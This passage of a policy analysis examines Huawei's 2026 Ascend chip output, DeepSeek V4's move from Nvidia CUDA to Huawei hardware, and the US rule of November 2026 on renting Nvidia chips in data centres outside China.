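The two later figures for 2025 agree closely, and both are about twice the target reported that summer. The target may have left out chips that Huawei could make using its stocks of foreign dies and memory. Epoch AI itself warned in 2025 that output might fall below 400,000 because of poor yields at SMIC. The concern about SMIC was reasonable, but many of the dies came from TSMC.

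Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support: 750,000 of the 950PR with slower memory, 430,000 of the 910C with stockpiled and smuggled HBM, and 320,000 of the 950DT, of which 240,000 would use Chinese HBM and 80,000 smuggled HBM. The total of 1.5 million matches the Wall Street Journal's report, but the 750,000 comes from a press account of Huawei's plans, so the two figures may not be fully independent.

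The figure of 320,000 950DTs for 2026 now looks too high. Xu did not expect volume deliveries before the turn of the year, and CXMT was only preparing limited HBM3E production in October. Without the 950DTs, the total drops to 1.18 million, close to the 1.14 million obtained by doubling IDC's count for the first half of the year. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship 62% more chips in the second half than in the first, during a memory shortage. It may still do so, but a figure between 1.1 and 1.5 million seems safer than either end.

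Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperCluster would combine 64 SuperPoDs with more than 520,000 950DT chips in total, well above Epoch AI's estimate of the chip's entire production in 2026. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists a system of almost a million chips, planned for 2027, among the company's "dazzling promises".

### Huawei's output and the H200s in Hong Kong

The 1.5 million Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate have as much computing power as 880,000 H200s. The lower estimate of 1.18 million chips is equivalent to 630,000 to 675,000 H200s, based on the white paper's speeds for the two versions of the 950PR rather than Huawei's rounded figure.

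| Huawei's output in 2026 | Chips | Equivalent in H200s | The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong as a share of this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 68% |
| The same without the 950DT | 1.18 million | 630,000–675,000 | 89–95% |
| Only chips with Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 | About 125,000 | About 480% |

The H200s that the Reuters report on AsiaOne said were in Hong Kong therefore have as much computing power as the chips Huawei makes in eight to eleven months. They also have more memory bandwidth than all 1.18 million Ascends combined, which match about 540,000 H200s on that measure.

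This makes it hard to argue that the H200 came too late to matter. Admitting the stock would have given Chinese companies the equivalent of most of another year of Huawei's production at once. Xu said that Ascend production fell far short of domestic demand and that the 910C had already sold out, so Huawei would have lost few immediate sales. The risk for Huawei was longer-term, because customers might have put off adapting their software to Ascend. The H200 stock was also a one-time supply, while Huawei can produce more chips every year. Beijing's refusal makes more sense as a bet on that later production than as a judgement that China already has enough chips.

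The bet could take a long time to succeed. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to make the equivalent of about a million H100s a year by 2028. Nvidia would be making about a hundred times as much by then.

### Controls on the ingredients

US and allied export controls affect each step of production, though not equally.

Export controls on chipmaking equipment are the oldest and probably the strictest. ASML cannot sell EUV machines to China. Yu said Chinese-made ones were still in development, and Epoch AI does not expect them before 2030. Without EUV machines, SMIC will stay at roughly the 5-nanometre level for the rest of the decade. The controls on other tools have gaps. For example, Washington controls some etching machines for stacked chips from the American company Lam Research, but equivalent machines from Japan's Tokyo Electron remain available. Most bonding, dicing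 and inspection tools are not controlled.

US and Taiwanese rules bar TSMC from making advanced chips for mainland companies. Huawei's purchases through Sophgo show how a large order could get past those rules, and the US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips also contains foundry provisions. Most of the industry designs its chips with software from two American companies, Cadence and Synopsys. Huawei has kept designing new chips since the American cut-off of 2019, so the control on design software seems to have slowed it less than the others.

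The United States restricted HBM much later, in December 2024. Those controls had little visible effect in 2025 because Huawei was still using memory it had stockpiled beforehand. The stockpile was due to run out during 2026, and the effects of the controls began to appear. In September, Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised prices by 20–50% as memory costs climbed, according to Popa. Chinese companies also turned to unofficial channels, where HBM can cost several times the normal price.

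The most important change in 2026 came from a rule that was more than a year old. Anyone judging the HBM controls by Huawei's 2025 output would have concluded that the controls had failed. The delay also gave CXMT almost two years to work on its own HBM before the shortage arrived.

### LogicFolding

Huawei hopes to get round its lack of EUV machines by stacking circuits in layers. In May 2026 its chip chief, He Tingbo, presented LogicFolding, a design that splits a processor's circuits between two or more layers of silicon bonded face to face. Some signals can then travel a short distance between layers instead of along a long wire across the chip. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reports her claim that Huawei will make 1.4-nanometre chips this way by 2031, three years after TSMC plans to.

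The "1.4 nanometres" refers to density. The transistors would remain at the 5- to 7-nanometre level, but Huawei counts the transistors in all the layers against the area of one layer. Such a chip would fit as many transistors into its footprint as a true 1.4-nanometre chip, but Epoch AI expects it to use more power, cost more and have a lower yield.

Huawei already uses the technique in the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone processor it announced on 7 September, according to Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026). Huawei says that folding raises density by 54%, cuts power use by 41% and raises peak speed by 13%. These are the company's own figures, but a chip in mass production is much better evidence for the technique than a conference talk.

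Two-layer AI accelerators would be much harder to make than two-layer phone chips. If Huawei bonds whole wafers before testing the dies, a chip works only if both of its layers do. At Epoch AI's illustrative defect rate, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only 1–2% of two-layer chips measuring 800 square millimetres. Testing the dies first and bonding only good ones would avoid much of this loss, but the process is slower. Accelerators are also harder to cool, because a phone chip gives off perhaps 10 watts and an accelerator several hundred, and heat from the lower layer has to escape through the upper one or through the package.

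TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* notes that engineers have had similar ideas for five decades, with little success because of cost and heat. It calls the quality of Chinese design software the biggest unknown. Mainstream design programs mostly assume a flat chip, and TrendForce's *Peking Univ. Unveils EDA for Huawei LogicFolding* (2026) describes a university prototype for folded chips.

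Export controls leave the first stage, bonding two wafers, fairly open. Buyers in China can still order the machines, which come mainly from the Austrian company EV Group. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of related machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But Huawei's 2031 target probably requires more than two layers, and the company would then need better tools for cutting and filling vertical connections. The US controls exports of some of those tools.

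Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030, according to NDTV's *Huawei Announces New Chip Design Breakthrough*. Nvidia reportedly intends to stack much denser silicon in its Feynman chips in 2028. Brookings cites LogicFolding among its reasons for thinking that China can do without American chips, but this timetable does not support that conclusion for the 2020s.

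## DeepSeek V4 on Huawei chips: how far software still ties China to Nvidia

Chinese companies that manage to get Ascend chips still need software that runs their models well. The best test so far is V4, a pair of models that DeepSeek released in preview on 24 April 2026. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4-Flash, with 284 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and each token uses 49 billion parameters in Pro and 13 billion in Flash. Hours after the release, Huawei announced that its Ascend systems could run the models.

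### What moving from CUDA to CANN involves

Developers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, which works with both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips. The framework does the arithmetic by calling kernels, small programs that each carry out one step on the chip. Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN both include kernels for common steps such as matrix multiplication. A model with an unusual design also needs kernels that neither includes, and engineers have to write and tune those separately for each kind of chip.

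*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute further trained the finished V4-Pro model on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which is built from 910C chips. With an openly published recipe, the model's own calculations used 11.67% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. The team nearly tripled this to 34.22% on the same hardware by reworking the software.

Ordinary matrix multiplication already ran well. Much of the waste came from V4's sparse attention, which saves work on long texts by using only selected earlier passages. One kernel for training this part took 17% of the computing time, but its arithmetic units were busy for less than a tenth of that time. Most of the rest was spent moving scattered pieces of data. A single training step also launched more than 200,000 kernels, about 40,000 of them just to convert numbers from one format to another. The team merged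 many of the small kernels so that data could stay on the chip between operations.

Number formats are a separate problem. V4 stores its experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers and much of the rest in 8 bits, but the 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode. Engineers have to convert the parameters to a larger format, which takes more memory, or to integers, which can make the answers less accurate. Different chips also add long lists of numbers in different orders, so rounding gives slightly different totals. DeepSeek wanted training and inference to agree to the last bit, which is harder with a second family of chips.

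The chips have to work together as well. In the profile that guided the Shenzhen team's changes, communication between chips accounted for 52% of the running time. DeepSeek has its own schedule for overlapping communication with computation, but each device has to hold two parts of the model at once. The team rejected a version of it because memory was nearly full. (Software treats a 910C as two devices with 64 gigabytes each, and the program was already using up to 54.6.)

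Finally, large training runs are often interrupted, and the software has to detect each failure, replace the chip and restart from a saved copy. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. DeepSeek also had sudden jumps in V4's training error, which recurred even after it went back to an earlier copy. It traced them to the model's design, but on unfamiliar hardware engineers would first have to rule out a faulty chip or kernel.

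### Why inference is easier to move

Running V4-Pro takes far less memory than training it. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.6 terabytes, which fits in the memory of 13 Huawei 910C chips. The training method in *SLAI T-Rex* stores three more numbers for every parameter. At four bytes each, those numbers alone take up 19.2 terabytes, the combined memory of 150 chips. The team moved this data to the servers' ordinary memory and fetched it back in pieces while the chips processed earlier ones.

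Training V4 also needs kernels that running it doesn't, because training traces errors back through every step of the model. Three of the most time-consuming kernels in the Shenzhen profile, including the attention kernel described above, do only this tracing, and together they took 27% of the computing time.

Failures also do less damage in inference than in training. If a server breaks down during inference, users lose a few answers and another server takes over. In training, thousands of chips must all finish each step before any can move on, and an undetected error can affect everything the model learns afterwards.

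### Which chips trained V4 and which run it

DeepSeek's account of V4's training settings gives token counts, batch sizes and learning rates, but does not name the chips used. When the model was released, Quartz reported that the split between Huawei and Nvidia hardware was not known. But the technical report describes several training kernels in terms of "streaming multiprocessors", Nvidia's name for the cores in its chips, so much of the training probably ran on Nvidia hardware.

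Huawei said that DeepSeek used its chips for part of V4-Flash's training, according to a Reuters report cited in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Fortune (2026) reported more broadly that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors to train its new model. Huawei had good reason to claim a role in training V4-Pro too if it could, so its narrower statement is probably more accurate. DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not said whether export bans covered them, according to Emirates 24/7's *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips*.

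The evidence on inference is much better. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, found that Huawei chips had run part of DeepSeek's paid service since the first day. By December, DeepSeek was handling "substantial production traffic" on Ascend 950 hardware with an updated model, V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

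| Task | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Original training of V4-Pro | Not disclosed | |
| Original training of V4-Flash | Partly Ascend, share not disclosed | Huawei's statement |
| Further training of V4-Pro in Shenzhen | Ascend 910C | *SLAI T-Rex* |
| DeepSeek's paid service at launch | Partly Ascend, share not disclosed | Shan and colleagues |
| V4.1 Flash in December 2026 | Ascend 950 for substantial traffic, share not disclosed | DeepSeek's statement |

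### What the two companies optimised

Huawei's engineers had early access. According to the South China Morning Post, they said inference had "significantly improved" because the companies worked together before the release. They combined kernels and ran independent parts of the model at the same time. In a trace of V4-Flash on the 950DT, for example, Shan and colleagues found that the chip could calculate the one expert that every token uses alongside the others, without adding any time. Huawei also moved some scheduling from the server's main processor to small processors on the Ascend chip, which avoids a slow round trip between the two.

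Part of V4's design suits Ascend chips. DeepSeek splits the experts into small groups, so that chips can compute one group while sending data for the next. Its report shows that communication then adds no delay if a chip performs no more than 6,144 operations for every byte it can send. At its peak 8-bit speed, a 950DT would need links of about 168 gigabytes per second to meet that limit, and Huawei rates its links at about 1,000 in each direction. An H200 would need 322, which it has only within its eight-chip server. This fits the Shenzhen measurements, in which traffic between experts made up only 14.5% of communication time on Huawei's system.

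DeepSeek tested the scheme on Nvidia and Ascend chips and reports that it ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good conventional code. DeepSeek gives one range for both, so the figure doesn't show which chip was faster. At the time, it published only the CUDA version. Ascend versions of several of its core libraries followed on 30 September (Shan and Patel, 2026, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*).

### Speed and price

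The most useful speed figures come from a two-hour snapshot of V4.1 Flash that DeepSeek disclosed on 1 December. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. Half received their first token within 277 milliseconds, and answers then arrived at about 138 tokens per second for each user.

That is fast enough for almost any use, but we can't infer much about cost from it, because TechNode's figures don't include how many chips were working or how many users shared them. The quick start also depended on caching, which reuses stored results from earlier processing of the same text. If V4.1 Flash is the same size as V4-Flash, reading 98,000 new tokens would take one 950PR nearly three seconds even at its peak 8-bit speed.

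A direct comparison with the H200 would be more informative. In June, Shan and colleagues had performance figures for Huawei's chips but were saving that comparison for a later article.

DeepSeek's prices are a poor substitute, because a company can sell below cost or raise its profit. They have also swung widely.

| V4-Pro, yuan per million tokens | At launch | After the 75% cut | Peak hours from 17 August | Off-peak from 17 August |
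|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input already in the cache | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| New input | 12 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Output | 24 | 6 | 27 | 13.5 |

DeepSeek made its 75% price cut permanent in May but did not say whether a larger supply of Ascend 950s was the reason, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026). Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026) reports that DeepSeek raised every rate in August with the full release of V4-Pro and set peak hours that cover most of the Chinese working day. The increase makes the earlier cut weak evidence that Chinese computing is cheap.

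The improved model may justify some of the price increase. But charging double during office hours is consistent with a shortage of chips at those times, and DeepSeek (2026) itself presented the off-peak discount as a way to schedule work more flexibly.

### Training on Chinese chips

DeepSeek had tried to train on Ascend before. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips for its next model, then expected to be called R2. Huawei sent a team of engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference.

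Yet Huawei had already trained a large model on its own chips. In May 2025 it described Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters and uses 39 billion of them for each token. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of their peak speed, and reported results comparable to DeepSeek's R1, a leading model of January 2025.

Huawei's experience with Pangu is compatible with DeepSeek's. Huawei knew its own hardware and used simulations to choose a model design that suited it, while DeepSeek wanted to train its own design and was competing with companies that could start immediately on Nvidia chips. Pangu shows that Ascend chips could train a large model in 2025, at least when Huawei used them, but it is weaker evidence that another company could have done so without losing months.

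By mid-2026 outside teams could do more with V4 on Huawei chips. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported in June that, according to the Shenzhen government, a team had adjusted all of V4-Pro's parameters on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. This is probably the project described in *SLAI T-Rex*. The training raised V4-Pro's average score on a set of planning and optimisation problems from 70.16% to 77.33%.

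This was post-training, which refines a model after its original training (pre-training) and needs far less computation. The final stage in Shenzhen used only about 10,000 examples, whereas DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, still judged that Chinese chipmakers were doing well in inference but struggling with training.

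Raw computing power is not the obstacle to pre-training a model of this size. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. On 10,000 chips, that would take:

- 128 days on 910Cs with the published recipe
- 44 days on 910Cs with the Shenzhen team's software
- 28 days on H200s running at 40% of their peak speed

The times are optimistic because a cluster of 10,000 chips usually runs less efficiently than one of 1,000, and the calculation leaves out interruptions. A cluster of 10,000 chips is only about 26 CloudMatrix systems, and Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 of these systems. Better software removes 84 of the 100 days that separate the slowest case from the H200, and the remaining 16 come mostly from the chip itself.

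DeepSeek reportedly plans to try again with its next model, V5, which it would train on Ascend chips. The Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported the plan on 3 November, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that the Ascend 950 would be the main training hardware. Training in 2027 would fit Huawei's plan to deliver 950DT systems in volume around the turn of the year.

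### Why DeepSeek was on the H200 list

In July, less than three months after V4's release, Beijing reportedly planned to admit a limited number of H200s, with DeepSeek among the possible recipients. That weakens the case that V4 shows China no longer needs Nvidia. DeepSeek had more help from Huawei than almost any other customer, yet officials still considered it a candidate for American chips. They intended the H200s for training, where the evidence for Huawei's Ascend chips is weakest.

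DeepSeek's place on the list may only show that it needed more chips of any kind, not that it wanted H200s because of CUDA. Shan and Patel write that the company "cannot buy the compute it needs", and buyers had taken every available 910C by August. The deliveries reported that month went to ByteDance and Tencent, and it is unclear whether DeepSeek ever received any.

Other buyers behaved similarly. In the week after V4's release, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba approached Huawei about new orders for the Ascend 950, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026). The same companies later ordered Nvidia's weaker graphics cards in huge numbers. Good software for Ascend therefore increased demand for Huawei's chips, with no sign that it reduced demand for Nvidia's.

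### Translating CUDA code

A company can try to translate kernels with software instead of rewriting them by hand. Moore Threads, for example, offers a tool that converts CUDA source code into code for its own system, MUSA. A developer then compiles and corrects the converted code. Other tools are meant to run compiled CUDA programs directly. That approach is legally risky because Nvidia's licence forbids developers to decompile programs built with its tools to run them on other companies' chips.

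A translated CUDA program can produce the same results but lose most of its speed. CUDA programs divide their work among thousands of small threads, while Huawei's 910C applies each instruction to a whole block of data and requires the programmer to plan how that data moves through the chip. The Ascend 950 supports both styles, which should make CUDA code easier to adapt. Wccftech credited the 950PR's success with Chinese customers to its resemblance to CUDA.

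DeepSeek writes many of its kernels in TileLang, a language that can be compiled for different chips. This saves programmers much of the work of rewriting kernels for a new chip, but engineers still have to tune the compiler for each one. The Shenzhen team found that kernels written in Triton, a similar language, gave correct results on the 910C but made poor use of its fast internal memory. The team rewrote some of them in Huawei's own language.

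AI coding tools may change how much software ties China to Nvidia. The Shenzhen team built an AI agent that repeatedly rewrites an Ascend kernel, tests it and measures its speed. The team also points out that current models were trained on much more published CUDA code than code for other chips. For now, AI coding tools probably help CUDA developers most, though Ascend developers have more kernels left to write.

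### The cost of several Chinese systems

Chinese developers have no single replacement for CUDA. Huawei has CANN, Moore Threads has MUSA, Cambricon has NeuWare, and other designers have their own systems. The Shenzhen profile of V4-Pro lists about 100 types of kernel. If the seven largest Chinese designers each maintained their own versions, they would have about 700 to write and test in total, compared with Nvidia's 100. Many are standard and already exist, but each new model design adds more.

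Shared software reduces the work of switching chips. TrendForce reports that Cambricon had V4 running on the day of release through vLLM, a free program for serving models that also supports Nvidia's chips. Developers who use vLLM can ignore many of the differences between chips if the chipmaker has made vLLM work on its own.

TrendForce calls V4 the first model that Chinese chips collectively supported from the start, but Shan and colleagues count only CUDA and CANN as ready on release day. They may be defining "support" differently. V4-Pro technically ran on AMD's MI355X at release, but produced only one or two tokens per second per user. AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times faster in 26 days.

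Nvidia had trouble too. One of its own programs for running models was written for an internal size of 4,096, but V4-Pro uses 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the error, and for more than a week the program produced corrupted answers on its default settings. The freely available CUDA programs worked from the first day. A large part of CUDA's advantage is that many outsiders write and repair software for it.

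### Is CUDA's hold weakening?

For inference, China's dependence on Nvidia's software is clearly weakening. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1 around the start of 2025, only CUDA could run them properly on the first day, according to Shan and colleagues. When V4 came out, Huawei's CANN could do so too. DeepSeek has since published the code it uses to serve customers on Huawei's Ascend chips, so other companies can build on it. As long as Chinese engineers cannot get H200s, they have a reason to add to this work, and most of what they write will remain useful if Nvidia returns. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's software by 2028, or even 2027.

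In a July headline, Li drew the opposite lesson, that the return to H200s showed why "CUDA still rules AI". That is a fair point about training, since Beijing was willing to make an exception to its own policy. But the exception doesn't show how much CUDA mattered, because a company short of chips would also want the H200 for its speed and memory.

CUDA is also improving. Between V4's release and early June, better software alone raised the output of Nvidia's B200 from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt. The production code DeepSeek released in December still supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips as well as Huawei's Ascend.

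V5 should be a much better test than V4 of whether China still depends on Nvidia's software. If DeepSeek pre-trains a leading model on Ascend chips without a long delay, it will be hard to argue that CUDA still ties Chinese developers to Nvidia. If it goes back to Nvidia again, as it reportedly did in 2025, the cause could be a shortage of 950DTs, which would suggest a problem with Huawei's factories and memory suppliers, or failed training runs, which would suggest a problem with Huawei's software or the reliability of its chips.

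## Renting Nvidia chips outside China, and the US rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese developers who preferred Nvidia's chips to Huawei's could legally rent them in other countries instead of importing them, and Brookings cites reports that ByteDance and Alibaba did so in Singapore and Malaysia. Sales inside China therefore understate how much American technology Chinese companies use. IDC counts only shipments in China, and Nvidia's accounts show a Singaporean customer when a Singaporean company buys servers and rents them to Alibaba.

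### How renting worked

The owner installs the chips in a data centre in, say, Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The tenant's engineers in China send it their code and training data, run the program and download the results. Distance hardly matters for training. At about four bytes per token, the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro come to roughly 130 terabytes of text, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about 30 hours.

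The tenant needed neither of the two permissions that an H200 needs to enter China. The chips stayed outside mainland China, so the NDRC had nothing to approve. BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through a cloud service fell outside its export rules, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Tenants could therefore also use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington does not license for China.

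The rules were less clear for Chinese companies that wanted to own chips abroad. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, that created an opening for Chinese companies' sites outside China. About a year later, the department announced that it would enforce licence requirements for companies headquartered in China, wherever their data centres were. It did not require anyone to switch off chips already installed, and Chinese companies could still rent from foreign owners.

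### How much Chinese companies rent

The large Chinese companies do not publish how many chips they rent abroad, so the evidence for each is limited. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. Brookings mentions ByteDance's leases but does not give their size. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, cites four unnamed sources on the 2027 budgets of all three companies for Nvidia chips and computing services.

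Brookings judged in June that the scale of this renting "seems marginal" and is too small to show that China relies on American chips. It gave no figure and based its view on Paul Triolo's argument that Chinese companies and the Chinese military can now do their work on domestic chips. The Reuters report on AsiaOne, by contrast, calls the computing power that the new US restrictions threaten "a key source" for the three companies.

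The business of one supplier, Megaspeed, gives a rough idea of how large the renting of Nvidia chips outside China could be. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that the Singapore company provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. That is more than three and a half times Nvidia's licensed H200 sales to China in the two quarters to October 2026, and about what Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in all of 2026. At $37,500 each, roughly the price of an H200 in China in October 2025, $12 billion would buy 320,000 H200s, with over a third of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's 2026 output.

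The $12 billion is the value of deals, and may include chips that Nvidia never delivered or that Megaspeed rented to customers elsewhere. Tang also reports that US authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and that Singapore and Malaysia have looked into possible diversion too.

In early November, Nvidia reportedly told data-centre customers abroad to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Cloud providers expected this to hurt their business. Nvidia would have had little reason to set such a limit unless some providers earned around half or more of their revenue from Chinese tenants.

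Investment figures for the host countries are less helpful. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. But that sum covers the whole sector, including buildings, power equipment and capacity for American companies.

None of these figures is a count, but together they suggest that "marginal" is too low an estimate. Even a modest number of rented chips can matter, because Chinese companies can rent stronger chips than they could import. A Blackwell B200 has 2.27 times the 16-bit speed of an H200. In the hypothetical high-end market, Huawei's 1.5 million Ascends made up 90% of the chips and 84% of the computing power. If Chinese companies also rented 100,000 B200s abroad, domestic chips' share of the computing power they used would drop to 69%, but the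 market-share figures would not change.

### When the new rule took effect

On 16 November 2026, BIS filed an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment. BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

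According to the text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register, and its 90-day period is for data centres that were already serving Chinese customers on a large scale. Press accounts differed on both points. Tang wrote that the rule took effect immediately, and Johnson wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to get licences.

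| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the rule |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | The 90 days for existing data centres end |

Shipments already on their way in November have a separate, conditional grace period of 30 days, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

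### Which rentals need a licence

A supplier now needs a US licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Those countries include China (with Hong Kong), Russia and Iran. US export law counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking who the data centre's customers are.

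The rule applies to data centres "wherever located", although Johnson describes it as a restriction on data centres in the embargoed countries. Whether the supplier needs a licence depends on where the customer is headquartered, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore, or by renting in Frankfurt instead of Johor.

If a data centre takes on a Chinese customer, even long after it received its chips, the owner or operator needs the licence, even if it had no part in the original export. The rule also applies to foreign-made servers with only a small share of American parts, although US export rules exempt many other products on that basis.

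The rule still works by controlling the chips and does not make renting them an export. Wiley Rein reads it as greatly narrowing the old cloud exemption without abolishing it. BIS will consider applications case by case, so Chinese tenants could in principle keep large rented clusters with US approval.

"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, added up over the chips that the customers can use. A B200 has a TPP of 36,000, against the H200's 15,832. The limits are therefore:

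- H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so 757 chips are allowed without a licence.
- B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3, so 333 chips are allowed.

That is about 95 of Nvidia's eight-chip H200 servers, or fewer than five of its 72-chip Blackwell racks. It is far too little to pre-train a leading model. DeepSeek would have needed more than a year to pre-train V4-Pro on 757 H200s running at 40% of their peak speed. But a cluster of that size is still useful for post-training. The Shenzhen team post-trained V4-Pro on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, which have a combined TPP of about 12.03 million, almost exactly at the limit.

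A Chinese company might try to rent 757 H200s in each of ten places, so the rule counts "linked" data centres together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites with network connections that let them share resources and work as one. The limit will probably restrict inference less than pre-training, because pre-training needs such connections between sites and inference mostly does not. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be central issues in the public comments.

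The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos in a feed. ByteDance could presumably go on renting any number of chips to choose videos for its apps. The same chips can train a language model, so how much the exemption helps Washington's opponents will depend on how closely suppliers and BIS check what customers run.

### Five countries and the foundries

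Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS says the risk of diversion in these countries is higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the State Department or the White House.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore buy Nvidia chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. The exemption applies only to the requirement for the five countries, so the American company would still need a licence to rent a large cluster to Alibaba.

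Host countries, as well as data centres, could face penalties under the rule. BIS says it will consider import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the US export system for any country that tolerates evasion. It may also put companies involved on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist.

A less noticed part of the rule concerns Chinese-designed chips. Since January 2025, BIS has told foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. They can do so through a chip designer or packaging company that BIS has approved, or through a designer that counts as authorised because it meets certain criteria (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The November rule removes some of these options when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a country for which AI chips now need a licence.

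TSMC, for example, will have fewer ways to accept an order from a Chinese-owned designer in Singapore without asking the US government. This should make it harder to obtain TSMC dies through another company, as Huawei did through Sophgo. The rule that restricts renting Nvidia chips may therefore also limit the supply of some Chinese alternatives.

### A data centre in Johor, before and after

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre in Johor with 2,000 B200s, and a Chinese AI company rents 1,000 of them. The rented chips have a combined TPP of 36 million, three times the limit.

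In September 2026 the US did not require a licence to export the chips to Malaysia, so the Malaysian company could buy them and rent them to the Chinese company, whose engineers logged in from Hangzhou. No American agency had to approve the arrangement.

Since 19 November, an order for another 1,000 chips for the same tenant has needed a licence for two separate reasons: the chips are going to Malaysia, and a Chinese company will use them. Getting rid of the tenant would remove only one of these reasons. The outcome for other arrangements varies:

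| Arrangement in Johor | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| New B200s, all for European tenants | No licence | Licence, because of Malaysia |
| The same chips for an American-owned data centre | No licence | No licence, but the exporter must report |
| 1,000 new B200s for a Chinese tenant that trains language models | No licence | Licence, whoever owns the data centre |
| 333 new B200s for that tenant, with no linked sites | No licence | Licence because of Malaysia, unless the owner is American |

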